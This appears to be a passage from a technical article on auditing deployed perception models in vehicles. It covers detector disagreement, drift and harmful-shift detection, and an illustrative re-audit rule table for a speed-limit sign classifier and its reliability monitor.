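Comparing two similar models misses roughly three-quarters of YOLOv8n's errors. Comparing five different detectors misses less than a quarter, but they disagree on a third of all objects, which is far too many for people to review. The rows are only roughly comparable, because extra detectors also add false detections to the total. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) limits the comparison to a zone around the vehicle that depends on its speed, steering angle and braking distance. This would reduce alarms, but a speed limit sign may be outside the zone when C first reads it.

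If people review only the frames on which models disagree, they never see errors that the models share. They also need to review a large random sample of accepted readings. If one accepted reading in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no errors.

Checking the results repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, repeated on new data every week, has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) provides a test that controls the overall risk of a false alarm however often the developer checks. The test needs some true labels, but they can arrive late, so it suits human review.

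*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that estimates the first model's errors. The developer uses labelled data to choose a threshold for the estimated error, then watches whether the share of cases above it rises in operation. Control of false alarms assumes the estimator does not wrongly flag a larger share of cases than before. On US census data from other states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

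In a car, the obvious error estimator is the reliability estimator, R. If a new camera makes the classifier, C, less accurate but R still scores C's readings at 0.95, the share of low scores doesn't change and the method raises no alarm. The method can detect that more of C's inputs come from conditions R already scores as difficult, but it can't audit R.

Drift detectors compare incoming images with the training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) applies the distance-based error estimate by Farhad and colleagues to batches of 50 images. The estimates were between 0 and 0.11 for ten batches of German traffic signs, and between 0.88 and 1 for ten batches of house numbers. House numbers are an easy test, because a traffic sign recogniser has no correct answer for them. In a second test, a person detector was given street scenes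 from another dataset, and the estimates were about 0.45. The article does not report how many people the detector missed, so the result shows that the images had changed but not that the detector had become worse. A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to label some of the new images and measure the detector's error directly.

### An illustrative re-audit rule for the speed limit sign

The rule below is illustrative and not prescribed by any standard. It continues the earlier safety argument, which allows one crash in 250,000 hours. That argument is based on 37,000 accepted readings in dry weather and 3,700 in rain, none of them wrong. The fleet has 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day.

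| Trigger | What the developer tests | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| C retrained | C and R on the full set of labelled signs, S against R in each condition | The cars keep the old version |
| R recalibrated | The same, using the stored record of C's readings | The cars keep the old scores; if only S fails, the developer grows a new tree |
| Camera replaced | New images in every condition | Cars with the new camera do not act on C's readings |
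| Snow added to the ODD | New images in snow, for each combination of light and sign size | Snow stays outside the ODD |
| More than 11% of 30 zone entries in rain | No new images, only the crash rate | The operator limits driving in rain |
| Drift alarm | 200 random accepted readings from the new conditions | The monitor rejects readings in those conditions |
| Ten different signs wrongly accepted in a week | The conditions those signs have in common | The monitor rejects readings in those conditions |
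| Six months without a full check | New random samples in dry weather and rain | The cars return to the last version that passes, or stop using C |

The 11% follows from the crash rate formula. With error limits of 0.01% in dry weather and 0.1% in rain, the claim of one crash in 250,000 hours holds only while at most 11.1% of zone entries happen in rain.

A single wrong reading can't by itself trigger a check, because the safety case already allows for some. At two zone entries an hour, the fleet may wrongly accept an average of up to 2.7 readings a week without breaking the limits. At that rate, ten or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 2,000. The count includes only errors that a map or a later image reveals, so a low count is weak evidence that the fleet is within the limits. A crash or near miss after a wrong reading should lead to an immediate check, whether or not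 it must be reported to the authorities.

Adding snow requires a large test sample even if snow is rare. Suppose snow accounts for 1% of zone entries, all of them previously dry. The crash limit then allows an error rate of about 0.11% in snow, and demonstrating this with the same confidence as for rain requires classifying about 3,400 different signs without an error. The joint confidence for dry weather, rain and snow would also fall from 95% to 92.5% unless the developer enlarges all the samples.

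The developer can reuse the labelled signs for several updates as long as nobody uses the results to improve C or R. This is hard to guarantee after a failed check, because the developer knows which signs C misread, so the next version needs new signs. Retesting the same version in the hope of a better result is also not allowed. A version that wrongly accepts one reading in 1,000 in rain has a 2.5% chance of passing one test of 3,700 readings and a 4.9% chance of passing at least one of two such tests.

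A new version that passes can first run in the cars without controlling them, while the old version still determines which signs the cars obey. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends this kind of trial for updated systems and lists possible responses to bad results, including restoring the earlier version, narrowing the operating range and using human review. For the sign monitor, the trial provides fresh scores from R and S in real traffic with little extra work. The developer still has to label a random sample of the readings the new version would have accepted, especially those the old version rejected.
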